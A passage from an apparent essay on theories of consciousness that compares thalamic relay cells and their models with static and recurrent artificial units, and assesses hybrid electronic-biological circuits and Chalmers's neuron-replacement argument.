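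The theory ties perception to a particular mechanism in a particular kind of cell, yet a model with 190 simplified cells reproduces the behaviour that is supposed to reveal that mechanism at work. A defender can fairly answer that a model of a mechanism need not do everything the mechanism does, just as a simulated storm does not make the computer wet. But then the match between the model's behaviour and the mouse's cannot support the claim that the cell's biology is essential, because the model lacks that biology.

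Whyte and colleagues found that inhibiting the dendrites and inhibiting the thalamus raised their model's threshold in different ways. They conclude that perceptual awareness depends on "the emergent action of the corticothalamic circuit as a whole" and not on single cells within it. If so, an artificial system might need the loops and the gating but not a copy of every cell. Suzuki and Aru instead call the metabotropic receptors themselves the switch of consciousness. If the receptors matter only because they let the top of the cell influence the bottom, a designer could replace them with a number between 0 and 1, as Whyte and colleagues' model does. Neither the whisker experiments nor the simulation has revealed another reason they might matter.

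## Static, recurrent and bursting units in artificial networks

Each simulated cell in Whyte and colleagues' ring keeps several quantities from one moment to the next, including two voltages and a variable that suppresses firing, while the units in most current AI systems keep none. How much this difference matters depends on what units without memory can do when another part of the system stores information about the past.

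### One pulse after two histories

A ReLU unit responds only to its present input. For example, if a unit has one input, a weight of 1 and no bias, a pulse that raises the input to 2 produces an output of 2 during the pulse, whether the input had been 0 or −16 for a long time beforehand.

For the relay cell, a convenient model is the one that Izhikevich published in *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003), a close relative of the equation that Whyte and colleagues use for their cell bodies. The model has two equations:

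dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

The voltage v, the input I and the brake u have the same roles as in the ring of cells, with v in millivolts and time in milliseconds. Here the cell spikes when v reaches 30 mV, then v resets to c and u rises by d. *Realization the model of network in Brain 2*, a thread on a neural simulator's user forum, lists the values for a thalamic relay cell as a = 0.02, b = 0.25, c = −65 and d = 0.05.

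The first equation is easier to follow in an equivalent form:

dv/dt = 0.04(v + 62.5)² − 16.25 − u + I

The squared term is never negative, so without input v rises until the unit spikes if u stays below −16.25, and can settle only if u is higher. At rest, v is −64.4 mV and u is −16.1, just above that limit.

A steady current of 2 raises the limit to −14.25, so the resting cell's u is now below it and the cell starts to fire. Each spike raises u, which falls partway back before the next one. The intervals between spikes lengthen from about 8 ms to about 20 ms, at which point u falls between spikes by as much as each spike raises it. The cell then stays in the tonic mode, firing about 50 single spikes a second for as long as the current lasts.

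A current of −16 instead holds the cell at −80 mV, and u sinks to −20. When the current stops, u is far below the limit of −16.25, so v climbs and the cell fires with no input. This rebound burst has five spikes, at intervals that lengthen from about 5 to 12 ms. Each climb and spike adds about 0.7 to u. After the fifth spike, u is close to −16.4, and it passes the limit before v can complete a sixth climb.

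In the same test, a pulse of 2 lasting 20 ms makes the rested cell fire twice. If the same pulse begins just as the −16 current ends, the cell fires four times during the pulse and keeps firing briefly afterwards. The current during the pulse is the same, so the difference must come from the state the cell carried over from before the pulse, mainly u.

In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) describes a similar test. A brief pulse that depolarises a model neuron by 10 mV does not make it fire, but the same pulse does if it follows a brief inhibitory input.

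An artificial network can pass this test with one extra connection. At each step, a second ReLU unit with output r receives 0.9 times its own last output and −0.1 times the input, so a long run of inputs at −16 drives r up to 16. The first unit now adds an eighth of r to its input.

| | Pulse after a long rest | Pulse straight after inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU unit, first three steps | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
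| Two ReLU units with feedback, first three steps | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 3.8, 3.6 |
| Izhikevich's relay cell, 20 ms | 2 spikes | 4 spikes |

Even without a pulse, the pair gives a fading output after inhibition ends, which is a crude form of rebound. Both units are still static, but the loop stores information about past activity. An engineer could instead build r into the first unit as a state variable. The arithmetic would be identical, and only the boundary of the unit would change.

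### How good a relay cell two equations make

The number of state variables limits what a unit can do. In Izhikevich's comparison, the leaky integrate-and-fire unit has a single variable, a voltage that leaks away, adds up input and resets after a spike. It needs only about four arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, but it cannot burst or rebound. Izhikevich's two-equation model needs 13, and with different values of its parameters a, b, c and d it reproduces 20 firing patterns of real neurons. However, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) warns that the model's behaviour can change with the size of the time step.

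The model also produces bursts by the wrong mechanism. In Izhikevich's description, u represents potassium channels opening and sodium channels inactivating, whereas a relay cell's rebound burst depends on T-type calcium channels. Drion, Franci and colleagues (2012) argue in *A Novel Phase Portrait for Neuronal Excitability* that simplified models need a calcium current to capture the two thalamic firing modes without unphysiological adjustments. In a University of Liège thesis, Coutisse extends the criticism to networks, finding that simple thalamic models such as Izhikevich's lack the slow dynamics of the calcium current. A unit that matches an isolated cell's response to a pulse can therefore still behave incorrectly in a circuit.

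The integrate-and-fire-or-burst model needs about as much computation as Izhikevich's model, at 9 to 13 operations. It adds one variable to the leaky unit to represent the inactivation of the T-type current. The model is cruder than Izhikevich's in other ways, but this variable corresponds to h in a real relay cell. Whether a theory of consciousness requires only a matching pattern of spikes, or also matching variables behind it, depends on the theory's functional grain.

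### What recurrent networks can approximate

A network is recurrent if its connections form loops, which can sustain activity as well as store information about the past. A single ReLU unit with a bias of 1 and a connection of −1 to itself alternates between 1 and 0 without external input. It can oscillate with only one state variable because it updates in discrete steps rather than continuously.

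Funahashi and Nakamura proved in 1993 how far this goes for smooth systems. Trischler and D'Eleuterio (2015), in *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation*, state the theorem and turn its proof into a method. Suppose a system's state is a list of numbers q, such as a neuron's voltage and gating variables, and changes by the rule dq/dt = F(q). The construction has two stages:

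1. Train an ordinary feedforward network, with one layer of hidden units, to output F(q) for any state q. An earlier theorem guarantees that a large enough network can do this as accurately as one likes.
2. Rearrange its weights so that the output continually updates the state and the hidden units feed back to one another. The feedforward network becomes a recurrent one that follows the same path as the original system.

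The theorem requires that F be smooth, that the state stay within a bounded region, and that the network start in a suitable state. The guarantee covers only a finite time T. The original theorem applies only to systems without outside input, but Chow and Li extended it to driven systems in 2000. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations meet these conditions, but Izhikevich's neuron does not because its state jumps at reset.

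The guarantee also weakens quickly. If the feedforward network's largest error is E, the recurrent network's error after time T is at most

(2E / L)(e^(LT) − 1)

where L measures how sharply F can differ between nearby states. With L at 0.1 per millisecond, the bound is about 2,900 times E after 50 ms and about 440,000 times E after 100 ms. Trischler and D'Eleuterio report that their networks do much better than this in practice. For a system that returns to a stable rhythm after a disturbance, small errors may also stay small, but the theorem does not promise it.

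The units in the theorem are not quite static either. Each applies a fixed S-shaped function to its state, but the state leaks away with a time constant that the proof requires to be large, so each unit is a slow, simple memory. On a digital computer, strictly static units can do the same job if each feeds its last value back to itself. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018) proves a similar finite-time result for another type of recurrent network.

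So a theory that requires only certain smooth dynamics somewhere in the system cannot rule out a network just because its activation functions are static. But the theorem does not show whether a given AI system has those dynamics, because a network that can approximate a relay cell does so only if it has the right weights.

### A deep network in place of one cell

Imitating a cell is much harder with a network without loops. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried this with a detailed computer model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell. They fed the model cell random input at synapses all over its dendrites, then trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, its voltage and whether it would fire.

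They began with a leaky integrate-and-fire cell, which a network with one hidden unit was enough to reproduce. The cell's voltage retains a trace of earlier input, but the hidden unit was static and had no memory, so they gave it the last 80 ms of input at once, with a separate weight for every synapse at every millisecond. The learned weights shrank for older inputs at the rate at which the cell's voltage leaks away.

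Imitating the layer 5 cell took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. The network explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage and predicted spikes with an area under the curve of 0.991. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, one hidden layer of 128 units did about as well. Most of the depth was therefore needed to imitate these receptors, which produce local spikes in the dendrites. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

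An area under the curve of 0.99 can still allow many false spikes, because a neuron is silent in most milliseconds. For the simple cell, Beniaguev and colleagues set the threshold so that the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. The network therefore predicted about two false spikes a second, while the cell fired 2.1 real ones. Many of the false spikes probably fell close to a real one.

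Beniaguev and colleagues call their network's size an upper bound, since a smaller network might exist that their training did not find, though people often cite the work as showing that one neuron equals a deep network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) later found a smaller model by changing the type of unit. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* describes a single unit with many memory variables, each fading at its own rate. At every step, a small network inside the unit uses the new input and the old memories to update those variables. The table shows how many adjustable numbers each model needed to predict the same cell's spikes about equally well.

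| Model | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Deep network with a window of past input | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory unit | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory unit with inputs grouped into branches | 8,000 |

About 20 memory variables had to last around 25 ms or longer. Much of the deep network's size therefore compensated for its lack of state.

A network fed a window of past input also cannot, at any size, reproduce an olive cell's oscillation in the absence of input, or a relay cell's rhythmic bursting. Once the input has been silent for longer than the window, every window is identical, so the output stays constant. This weakness did not show in the layer 5 model because Beniaguev and colleagues drove it with a continuous stream of synaptic input.

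Several projects from 2026 keep the neuron's internal state and learn only part of the cell. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) puts small networks inside a conventional model neuron. These networks learn ion channel behavior from voltage recordings alone, in about ten minutes on one processor. *BrainFuse* (2026) runs Hodgkin–Huxley units in AI software and reports that they follow a layer 5 cell more closely than leaky integrate-and-fire units do. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (November 2026) uses neural operators, networks that learn to turn one whole function, such as an input over time, into another.

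In contrast, Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, finds that models equivalent to simple static units explain most of the variability in neuronal activity in several brain regions and species. The results conflict less than they seem to. Lynn predicts a neuron's activity from that of other recorded neurons, and a model can explain most of the activity while missing rare events. In the alert monkeys described earlier, bursts made up less than 2% of a relay cell's spikes, so a model that missed every burst could still score well. But if Lynn is right, a theory that depends on complex single cells needs evidence that the complexity matters in ordinary brain activity, not only that cells are capable of it.

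### Units in current AI systems

The units inside most language models are static. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each pass, the tokens so far go through a fixed series of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs another pass. Information doesn't flow backwards within a pass, but the system as a whole has a loop because each output becomes part of the next input.

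Between passes the system also stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, but only to save time, since it could compute them again from the text. The text is therefore the real state of the system. Unlike the state of a neuron, it changes only when a new token arrives. In a relay cell, h drifts towards its target value at every moment, with or without input, whereas a language model paused for an hour continues as if no time had passed. The loop can make a model write the same phrase over and over, but the period of this repetition is measured in tokens rather than milliseconds.

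Gebhardt, Ororbia and colleagues (2026) write in *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics for Computational Neuroscience* that a deep network only "exists" while data passes through it, whereas the units of a spiking network operate continually. This is true of the mathematics, since a spiking unit's equations define its behavior even without input, but the unit may do very little. Without input, a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the most common kinds in spiking networks, decays to rest and stays there. Another unit in the guide, the resonate-and-fire unit, has two linked variables and responds best to input at its own frequency. A spiking network may therefore contain nothing like the intrinsic activity that Llinás describes, and one has to check its units' equations to find out.

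Neuromorphic chips, which build spiking units into hardware, face a trade-off between the number of units and what each can do. *Minimal Neuron Circuits* (Nabil, Kumar and Almurib, 2025) reports that Intel's Loihi 2 chip has about a million neurons and that the Hala Point system, which combines 1,152 such chips, has about 1.15 billion. At that scale, every extra component in a unit adds up across the system. The paper presents two small bursting circuits, made by adding a very slow potassium current to a circuit that already spikes. The slow current builds up during a burst until it stops the firing, then fades until firing can begin again. This bursting occurs under steady excitation, unlike the relay cell's low-threshold burst.

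Engineers usually add such dynamics for a practical purpose. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Characterizing Privacy Leakage in Spiking Neural Networks*, study whether an attacker can tell which records a network was trained on. Imposing burst-like patterns on the network made this harder but reduced accuracy. Networks whose units produced their firing patterns through their own adaptation variable also leaked less, without losing accuracy. Adding random noise did not give the same benefit. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) varies the number of memory variables in each unit of a network of leaky memory units, to test how the complexity of single units affects the best way to connect them.

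The word "bursting" in a paper's abstract can describe a network's input rather than its units. In *Relaxing in Warped Spaces* (Tsutsumi and Niebur, 2026), the bursts are rhythmic signals that the experimenters feed into the network during training. The network combines slow units with others so fast that Tsutsumi and Niebur treat them as static.

In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (November 2026) simulated a rat that comes closer to the biology. Its body has 38 movable degrees of freedom, and its controller is modelled on the spinal cord. Most of the controller's units have one state variable, a leaky voltage. In each limb, the unit that drives flexion also has an adaptation variable, which makes it burst even without rhythmic input. The flexion and extension units inhibit each other, as in Graham Brown's half-centres, but here the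 flexion unit is rhythmic by itself.

Bhattasali and colleagues fixed the rhythm circuit in advance and trained only the parts that process sensation and shape the movement. The model rat learned to stand, walk, trot and bound without copying recordings of real rats, and it changed gait as the commanded speed increased. When the researchers silenced two types of unit that keep the left and right limbs alternating, the rat bounded instead of trotting, as mice without the corresponding cells do. The gait changed abruptly as those units became less active. The rat kept trotting until their activity fell to about 35% of normal, and it was bounding by 10%.

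Ordinary feedforward networks, which have no state, also learned to move the same body. Some reached about as high a training score as the controller with bursting units, though with unnatural postures and gaits. They could do this because the body has state, and its sensors report the positions and speeds of its limbs back to the network at every step. The built-in rhythm seems to help produce a natural gait, but the controller differed from the feedforward networks in many other ways. The reported ablations also left the bursting units intact, so they do not show whether the rhythm has to come from single units.

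### Dynamics in one unit or across many

A system made of static units can still be dynamic, because its state can be held in a feedback connection, a stored text or a body. If a theory requires certain dynamics only somewhere in the system, anyone using it to exclude a machine has to consider all of these first. Llinás's third step, coherent gamma-band activity, is a requirement of this kind.

Dendritic integration theory has a more local requirement, that activity pass from the apical dendrite of a layer 5 cell to the body of the same cell. If an engineer replaced every layer 5 cell in a simulated cortex with a copy of Beniaguev and colleagues' network, each group of 896 channels would send out nearly the same spikes as the cell it replaced. The group could be called a cell, since the theory doesn't require a cell to be a single unit in a program. But the group predicts the cell's output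 from a record of the cell's input, and no quantity in it has to correspond to a calcium plateau or to the coupling between the two ends of the cell. Spieler and colleagues likewise say that the parameters of their unit have no direct biophysical meaning.

One way to check for such a correspondence is to intervene. In Whyte and colleagues' model, setting the coupling variable to zero separates the dendrite from the cell body, much as anaesthetics do in a mouse. In the pair of ReLU units, cutting one feedback connection removes the rebound. If no change to a group of units has the effect that blocking the coupling has in the cell, the group reproduces the cell's behaviour but not the mechanism central to the theory. The difference matters most under unusual conditions, such as anaesthesia, which the training data may not have included.

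A language model could arguably meet one of the two requirements without the other. If it were asked to work through Izhikevich's equations, writing down v and u at every time step, and made no mistakes, the text would contain a rebound burst. The value of u would carry over from line to line, as it does in any other simulation of the cell. Whether dynamics computed this way count as real is a separate dispute. Even if they do, u would be in the text and not in any of the model's units, so a theory that requires state within each unit would still exclude the language model.

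## Replacing a living neuron with an artificial one

An engineer can compare an artificial unit with a relay cell by giving both the same input. A harder test is to connect the artificial unit to living neurons and see whether they behave as they did with the original cell. Physiologists have connected artificial and living neurons since the early 1990s, often with a method called the dynamic clamp.

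### A computer in the loop

The dynamic clamp uses a computer to simulate a missing channel, or a missing cell that would have sent signals to the living one. An electrode measures the living cell's voltage, V. The computer calculates the current from I = g(V − E), where g is the missing channel's conductance and E is its reversal potential, and passes that current through the electrode. The current changes the voltage, so the computer repeats the measurement and calculation thousands of times a second.

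If the computer imitates an inhibitory synapse with a conductance of 10 nS and a reversal potential of −80 mV, the driving force is 20 mV when the cell is at −60 mV, and the electrode draws 200 pA out of the cell. It draws 100 pA at −70 mV and none at −80 mV. A fixed current of 200 pA could push the cell well below −80 mV, which the synapse could not do.

De Zeeuw and colleagues used this method to give olive cells extra calcium channels. *Corticothalamic Synaptic Noise as a Mechanism for Selective Attention in Thalamic Neurons* describes using it to imitate thousands of inputs from the cortex to relay cells. The method is limited because the current enters at the tip of the electrode instead of all over the dendrites, and because it carries no calcium. An artificial T-type current can therefore depolarise a cell, but it can't trigger the chemical effects of calcium inside it.

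The same equipment can connect a living cell to a simulated one. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992) used a signal-processing board to run model neurons fast enough to exchange signals with a living network.

Ten years later, Le Masson and colleagues applied the idea to the thalamus in *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits* (2002). The later review *Exploring spike transfer through the thalamus using hybrid artificial-biological neuronal networks* (2004) describes such circuits as a living relay cell, in a slice of thalamus, connected to silicon circuits or software that supplied the signals from the retina and the inhibitory reticular cell.

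This arrangement let the researchers set the strength of the inhibitory feedback directly. Above a critical strength, the circuit tended to oscillate, and the relay cell's output stopped following the signals from the retina, much as the cortex loses contact with the senses in sleep. With weaker feedback, or with noradrenaline, the output followed the retinal signals more closely.

A living relay cell can thus take part in a sleep-like rhythm with a partner that has no ion channels. But the relay cell still had its own T-type channels, so the experiment did not replace the cell that has the two firing modes. In *Cortically-Controlled Population Stochastic Facilitation as a Plausible Substrate for Guiding Sensory Transfer* (2013), Béhuret, Deleuze and colleagues later added simulated input from the cortex, again using living thalamic cells.

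### Electronic neurons in a lobster circuit

A team at the University of California, San Diego, replaced a neuron in a 14-neuron circuit of the California spiny lobster. The circuit generates a rhythm that controls the muscles that move shredded food out of the stomach. The team published the work in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000), and two of its leaders describe it in a shorter article, *Physics and Medicine* (Abarbanel and Selverston, 2000).

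The team first recorded from neurons isolated from the rest of the circuit. Three or four independent quantities were typically enough to describe how a cell's voltage changed, although the cell has far more interacting parts. The researchers then built an analog circuit that follows three equations, one for the voltage, one for a fast current and one for a slow current. The parts cost $7.50 (UCSD, 1999).

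When the team deliberately damaged one neuron, the others oscillated too irregularly for the muscles to use their signals. Connecting the electronic neuron in its place restored the normal rhythm. Renaud-Le Masson and colleagues had already reported hybrid circuits in 1992, although UCSD announced this experiment as the first time artificial and biological neurons had worked together in a network.

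Restoring a regular rhythm is a fairly lenient test of a replacement neuron. *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* reports that one type of neuron from the lobster's stomach circuits fires chaotically when isolated, but fires regularly when another neuron inhibits it or when it receives simple periodic pulses of current. A device much cruder than the electronic neuron might therefore restore some regularity. The electronic neuron's voltage also follows the same waveform as the original's, and it responds to its neighbours as well as driving them, which is better evidence that it resembles the neuron it replaced.

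The UCSD researchers planned to replace the other neurons one at a time next. *A network of electronic neural oscillators* describes a related test outside the animal. Three connected electronic neurons burst together much as the circuit's living pacemaker group does, and the researchers compared how the electronic and living groups responded to a rhythmic current. *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord* describes another hybrid, in which Jung, Brauer and Abbas joined a lamprey's spinal cord to a chip that imitates its movement circuits. When signals ran both ways, the cord and chip produced a stable, lasting oscillation.

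### Chips fitted to recordings

The lobster team set its circuit to behave like a type of neuron, whereas more recent work tries to copy an individual cell. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) designed chips in which small circuits imitate separate ion channels. They injected an irregular current into a rat neuron, taken from either the hippocampus or the part of the brainstem that controls breathing, and fitted the chip's equations to about 0.9 seconds of the neuron's voltage. They then used the equations to predict the neuron's response to other currents.

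Across 60 different currents, the predictions matched the voltage by 94 to 97%. They matched spike timing much less well, as four of the tests show. Spike coincidence measures how many spikes occur at the same moments in both records, corrected for chance.

| Neuron | Voltage match | Spike coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal, first test | 94% | 29% |
| Hippocampal, second test | 95.5% | 43% |
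| Respiratory, first test | 95% | 71% |
| Respiratory, second test | 94% | 56% |

The two measures can differ this much because spikes are so short. The voltage match is 100% minus the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the voltage range. Suppose a cell fires ten times a second, and each spike is a triangle 1 ms wide that spans the whole range. A model that misses every spike but is otherwise perfect has an error of √(0.01/3), or about 6%, so it still scores 94%, even though it would be useless to downstream neurons, which respond to spikes.

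Some of the mismatch may come from the living cell. Abu-Hassan and colleagues note that a neuron given the same steady current twice does not fire at the same moments, because small fluctuations in its voltage shift the spikes. Even a perfect copy would score below 100%. But they tested with irregular currents partly to avoid this problem, so these fluctuations probably do not explain the whole mismatch.

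They also fitted their equations to a simulated neuron with the parameters of a thalamic relay cell, and spike coincidence reached 91 to 97%. But the simulated neuron had only sodium, potassium and leak channels, and without T-type channels the test covers the tonic mode at most. The predictions were also least accurate during strong hyperpolarisation, when a real relay cell's T-type channels recover. More types of channel could be added to the design, so a chip with both modes may well be possible, but this experiment did not produce one.

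### Many recipes for one rhythm

A replacement neuron does not necessarily need the same internal settings as the cell it replaces. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated this with a simplified simulation of the lobster's pyloric circuit, which researchers at UCSD had repaired. Its three model cells, which burst in a fixed order, represent the pacemaker group and two groups of followers.

The researchers chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower and six of the other, with different channel densities. That gives 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells. Of the seven synapses connecting the cells, four had five possible strengths and three had six, giving 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. Together these make 20,250,000 circuits, and the team simulated them all.

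About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every measure fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and most synapses ranged from absent in some circuits to extremely strong in others. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

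Different combinations of channel densities can therefore produce the same rhythm. A theory of consciousness that required a particular rhythm would need a further reason to require particular channel densities. Real animals seem to use some of these different combinations, since physiologists have measured severalfold differences in channel density between the same neurons in different animals. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether a database of simulations can settle how widely living circuits vary. For the question of replacement, it is enough that different combinations can work, however widely living circuits vary.

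Almost 98% of the circuits failed to match the lobsters, so the result does not show that any combination of cells and synapses will work. Circuits with identical synapses but different cells could produce very different rhythms, as one would expect if types of neuron are not interchangeable. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models of the same circuit with similar rhythms, then randomly changed either the cells' own conductances or the synapses. In every model, changes to the cells disrupted the rhythm more.

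All the circuits in both studies also consist of neuron-like units. Each cell in Prinz and colleagues' study has eight kinds of membrane conductance, and every version of the pacemaker bursts on its own. Both studies vary the amount of each component in a cell, but neither replaces a cell with a different kind of unit.

Stolting and Beer (2026) use a model further from biology in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*. Their three units have no ion channels and no spikes. Each has one state variable, which changes gradually, and an S-shaped output. A "burst" is any period when the output exceeds half its maximum. With suitable connections, the units still burst in the right order, and this rhythm depends on both the connections and the gradual changes within each unit. The network would satisfy a theory that requires only the right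 burst order, but not one that requires spikes within each burst.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing two apparently identical circuits can reveal differences between them. For example, injecting current into one cell in each circuit may shift their rhythms in different ways. Circuits that match under normal conditions therefore match only at one level of functional detail.

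### Chalmers's replacement argument

UCSD's plan to replace every neuron one by one resembles a thought experiment in the philosopher Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers uses it to argue that a system's functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, fully determines its conscious experience.

The main argument assumes the opposite and tries to show that this leads to something unbelievable. Applied to relay cells, it goes like this:

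1. Suppose a silicon system could have the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious person's brain but no experience.
2. Then a series of intermediate systems connects the two. In the first, a chip replaces one relay cell. The chip bursts when the cell would have burst, fires single spikes when the cell would have done so, and affects other cells in the same way. Each later system has one more chip, until no neurons of any kind remain.
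3. Somewhere in the series, experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
4. A sudden disappearance is implausible, because a single chip would make the difference between full experience and none.
5. If experience fades, some system in the middle has only a faint trace of it. But its organisation has not changed, so it still says and judges that it sees a vivid red. It would be thinking clearly and yet be badly wrong about its own experience, which Chalmers also finds very implausible.
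6. So the supposition is false, and the silicon system is conscious.

A companion argument, "dancing qualia", covers the possibility that silicon produces a different experience instead of none. In this thought experiment, a switch transfers control between part of a person's brain and a silicon copy of it. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience from red to blue and back. The person would not notice, because the organisation stays the same. Chalmers thinks this is too far-fetched to accept.

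The argument requires each replacement to keep the organisation the same. A relay cell's response to a pulse depends on its recent voltage, which a static unit cannot take into account, so replacing even one relay cell with a static unit changes the organisation. The argument therefore fails at its second step and does not support such replacements.

A person with static units might still be conscious. Mice without Cav3.1 lack the burst mode in their relay cells, but they still wake and explore. Chalmers argues that preserving the brain's organisation is enough to preserve consciousness, but he does not establish how much of that organisation a brain could lose. His argument would also apply to a group of static units with feedback connections, if the group reproduced both modes and their timing closely enough.

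The argument also doesn't guarantee that anyone can build the chip. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which only materials like neurons can realise the required organisation. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, considers whether the organisation might depend on molecular behaviour too detailed for electrical circuits to reproduce. Shiller thinks the evidence for this is limited, and cites the abilities of modern neural networks as evidence against it. But those abilities mainly show that circuits can produce intelligent behaviour, not that they can reproduce what goes on inside a neuron.

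### How exact a replacement has to be

The philosophers Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith object to the idea of a chip that "does the same thing" as a neuron. Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that what a part does limits what it can be made of. If a neuron only had to send all-or-nothing pulses, many materials would work. But brain activity involves much more than electrical signalling, and each further function rules out more materials. A relay cell, for example, responds to acetylcholine and changes its synapses over time.

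Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that no perfect functional duplicate exists in different hardware. Functional sameness comes in degrees. A chip might take a millisecond longer over some step, or slightly alter the timing of two parallel processes. These small differences accumulate with each replacement, both inside the brain and in the person's behaviour. Experience could therefore change as neurons are replaced, "first a little, then a lot", without the strange mismatch between experience and organisation that Chalmers describes.

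Chalmers answers that biological noise makes a neuron's response to a given input vary randomly within some range. If the chip's response falls within that range, the neuron could have produced it too, so the chip does as well as the neuron reliably can. In *The Conscious Mind*, he writes that for duplicating cognitive capacities "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

Godfrey-Smith replies that this compares single responses, whereas neurons change through their own activity. In an example from Stolting and Beer, a neuron removed from a crustacean's pyloric circuit first falls silent and responds to stimulation with single spikes. After three days in culture, it responds to the same stimulation with bursts. A chip with fixed settings could match the neuron perfectly on the first day but no longer match it on the third.

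A better chip could adjust itself too. Stolting and Beer gave their artificial units rules for doing so, and in some of their networks these rules restored the burst order after a disturbance. In others, no version they tried worked reliably. The noise answer therefore also requires the chip's long-term changes to stay within the range of changes the neuron could have undergone.

Whether small timing errors build up depends on the circuit. Suppose chips replace a group of cells oscillating at 40 Hz, and each of their cycles is 0.1 ms too long. Without correction, they would be half a cycle behind the original rhythm after 125 cycles, or about 3 seconds. But connected oscillators can pull each other back into step, and an input can reset them, as in the olive. Abu-Hassan and colleagues found that small timing differences between their chip and its equations corrected themselves while both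 received the same current. Errors in learning are probably harder to correct than errors in phase.

Consciousness is also unlikely to depend on exact timing. Ion channel gates typically move two to three times faster for every rise of 10 °C, so a mild fever of 2 °C above normal speeds them up by roughly 15 to 25%, yet people with such a fever remain conscious. A defender of Chalmers could use this to restate his argument to cover close copies, claiming that a tiny change in organisation should not cause a huge change in experience. This seems reasonable for one chip, but it does not show that the combined change stays tiny after billions of replacements.

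If they do not, the final system has a different organisation, and a functionalist can accept that its experience differs too. Godfrey-Smith's objection therefore removes a reason to believe that the material doesn't matter, without showing that it does. He acknowledges this and argues separately that biology matters, based partly on physical oscillations in the brain.

### What a restored rhythm leaves open

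According to Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher Ned Block thinks the argument begs the question even if the chips work perfectly. Replacing the hardware might change experience without changing behaviour, and whether it would is the point in dispute. Block also mentions practical obstacles, such as the slow spread of chemical signals through the fluid around neurons and the many kinds of molecule that pass through gap junctions, but sets them aside for the sake of argument.

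The noise answer does not address this objection, because it concerns only whether a chip can be close enough to a neuron. Chalmers's better defence is the fifth step, which relies on the claim that a clear-thinking person could not be so wrong about their own experience, rather than inferring experience directly from behaviour. This claim is somewhat persuasive, since people normally learn what they are experiencing by having the experience. But someone who already thinks that experience depends on biology can reply that replacing neurons would break the connection between experience and judgement. The argument makes that view look less plausible but does not refute it.

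The hybrid-circuit experiments mainly support the second step, by making it more believable that an artificial part can exchange signals with living neurons and take over a role in their rhythm. So far they support this only for small circuits and at a fairly coarse level of detail. They provide no evidence about the fifth step, because the researchers measured voltages and spikes in slices, isolated nerve tissue and a lobster's stomach circuit, none of which could report an experience.

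Replacing neurons in a person who can talk would not settle the matter either. If the chips preserved the organisation, the person would report that nothing had changed, and both sides expect that report. If the person instead said that colours were fading, the chips would have changed the organisation, so the experiment would no longer test Chalmers's argument.

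## Simulated rhythms and physical rhythms

The electronic neuron in the lobster's stomach circuit had a real voltage that rose and fell with the voltages of the living cells. In a program, the same rhythm would be a series of numbers. Suppose an ordinary computer calculates every current in a large network of relay cells and cortical cells, accurately enough that a physiologist could not tell its voltage traces from recordings of real cells. The simulated relay cells switch between burst and tonic firing, and the loops between thalamus and cortex settle into a 40 Hz rhythm. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires this rhythm has to decide whether the computer has it or only represents it.

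### What happens inside the computer

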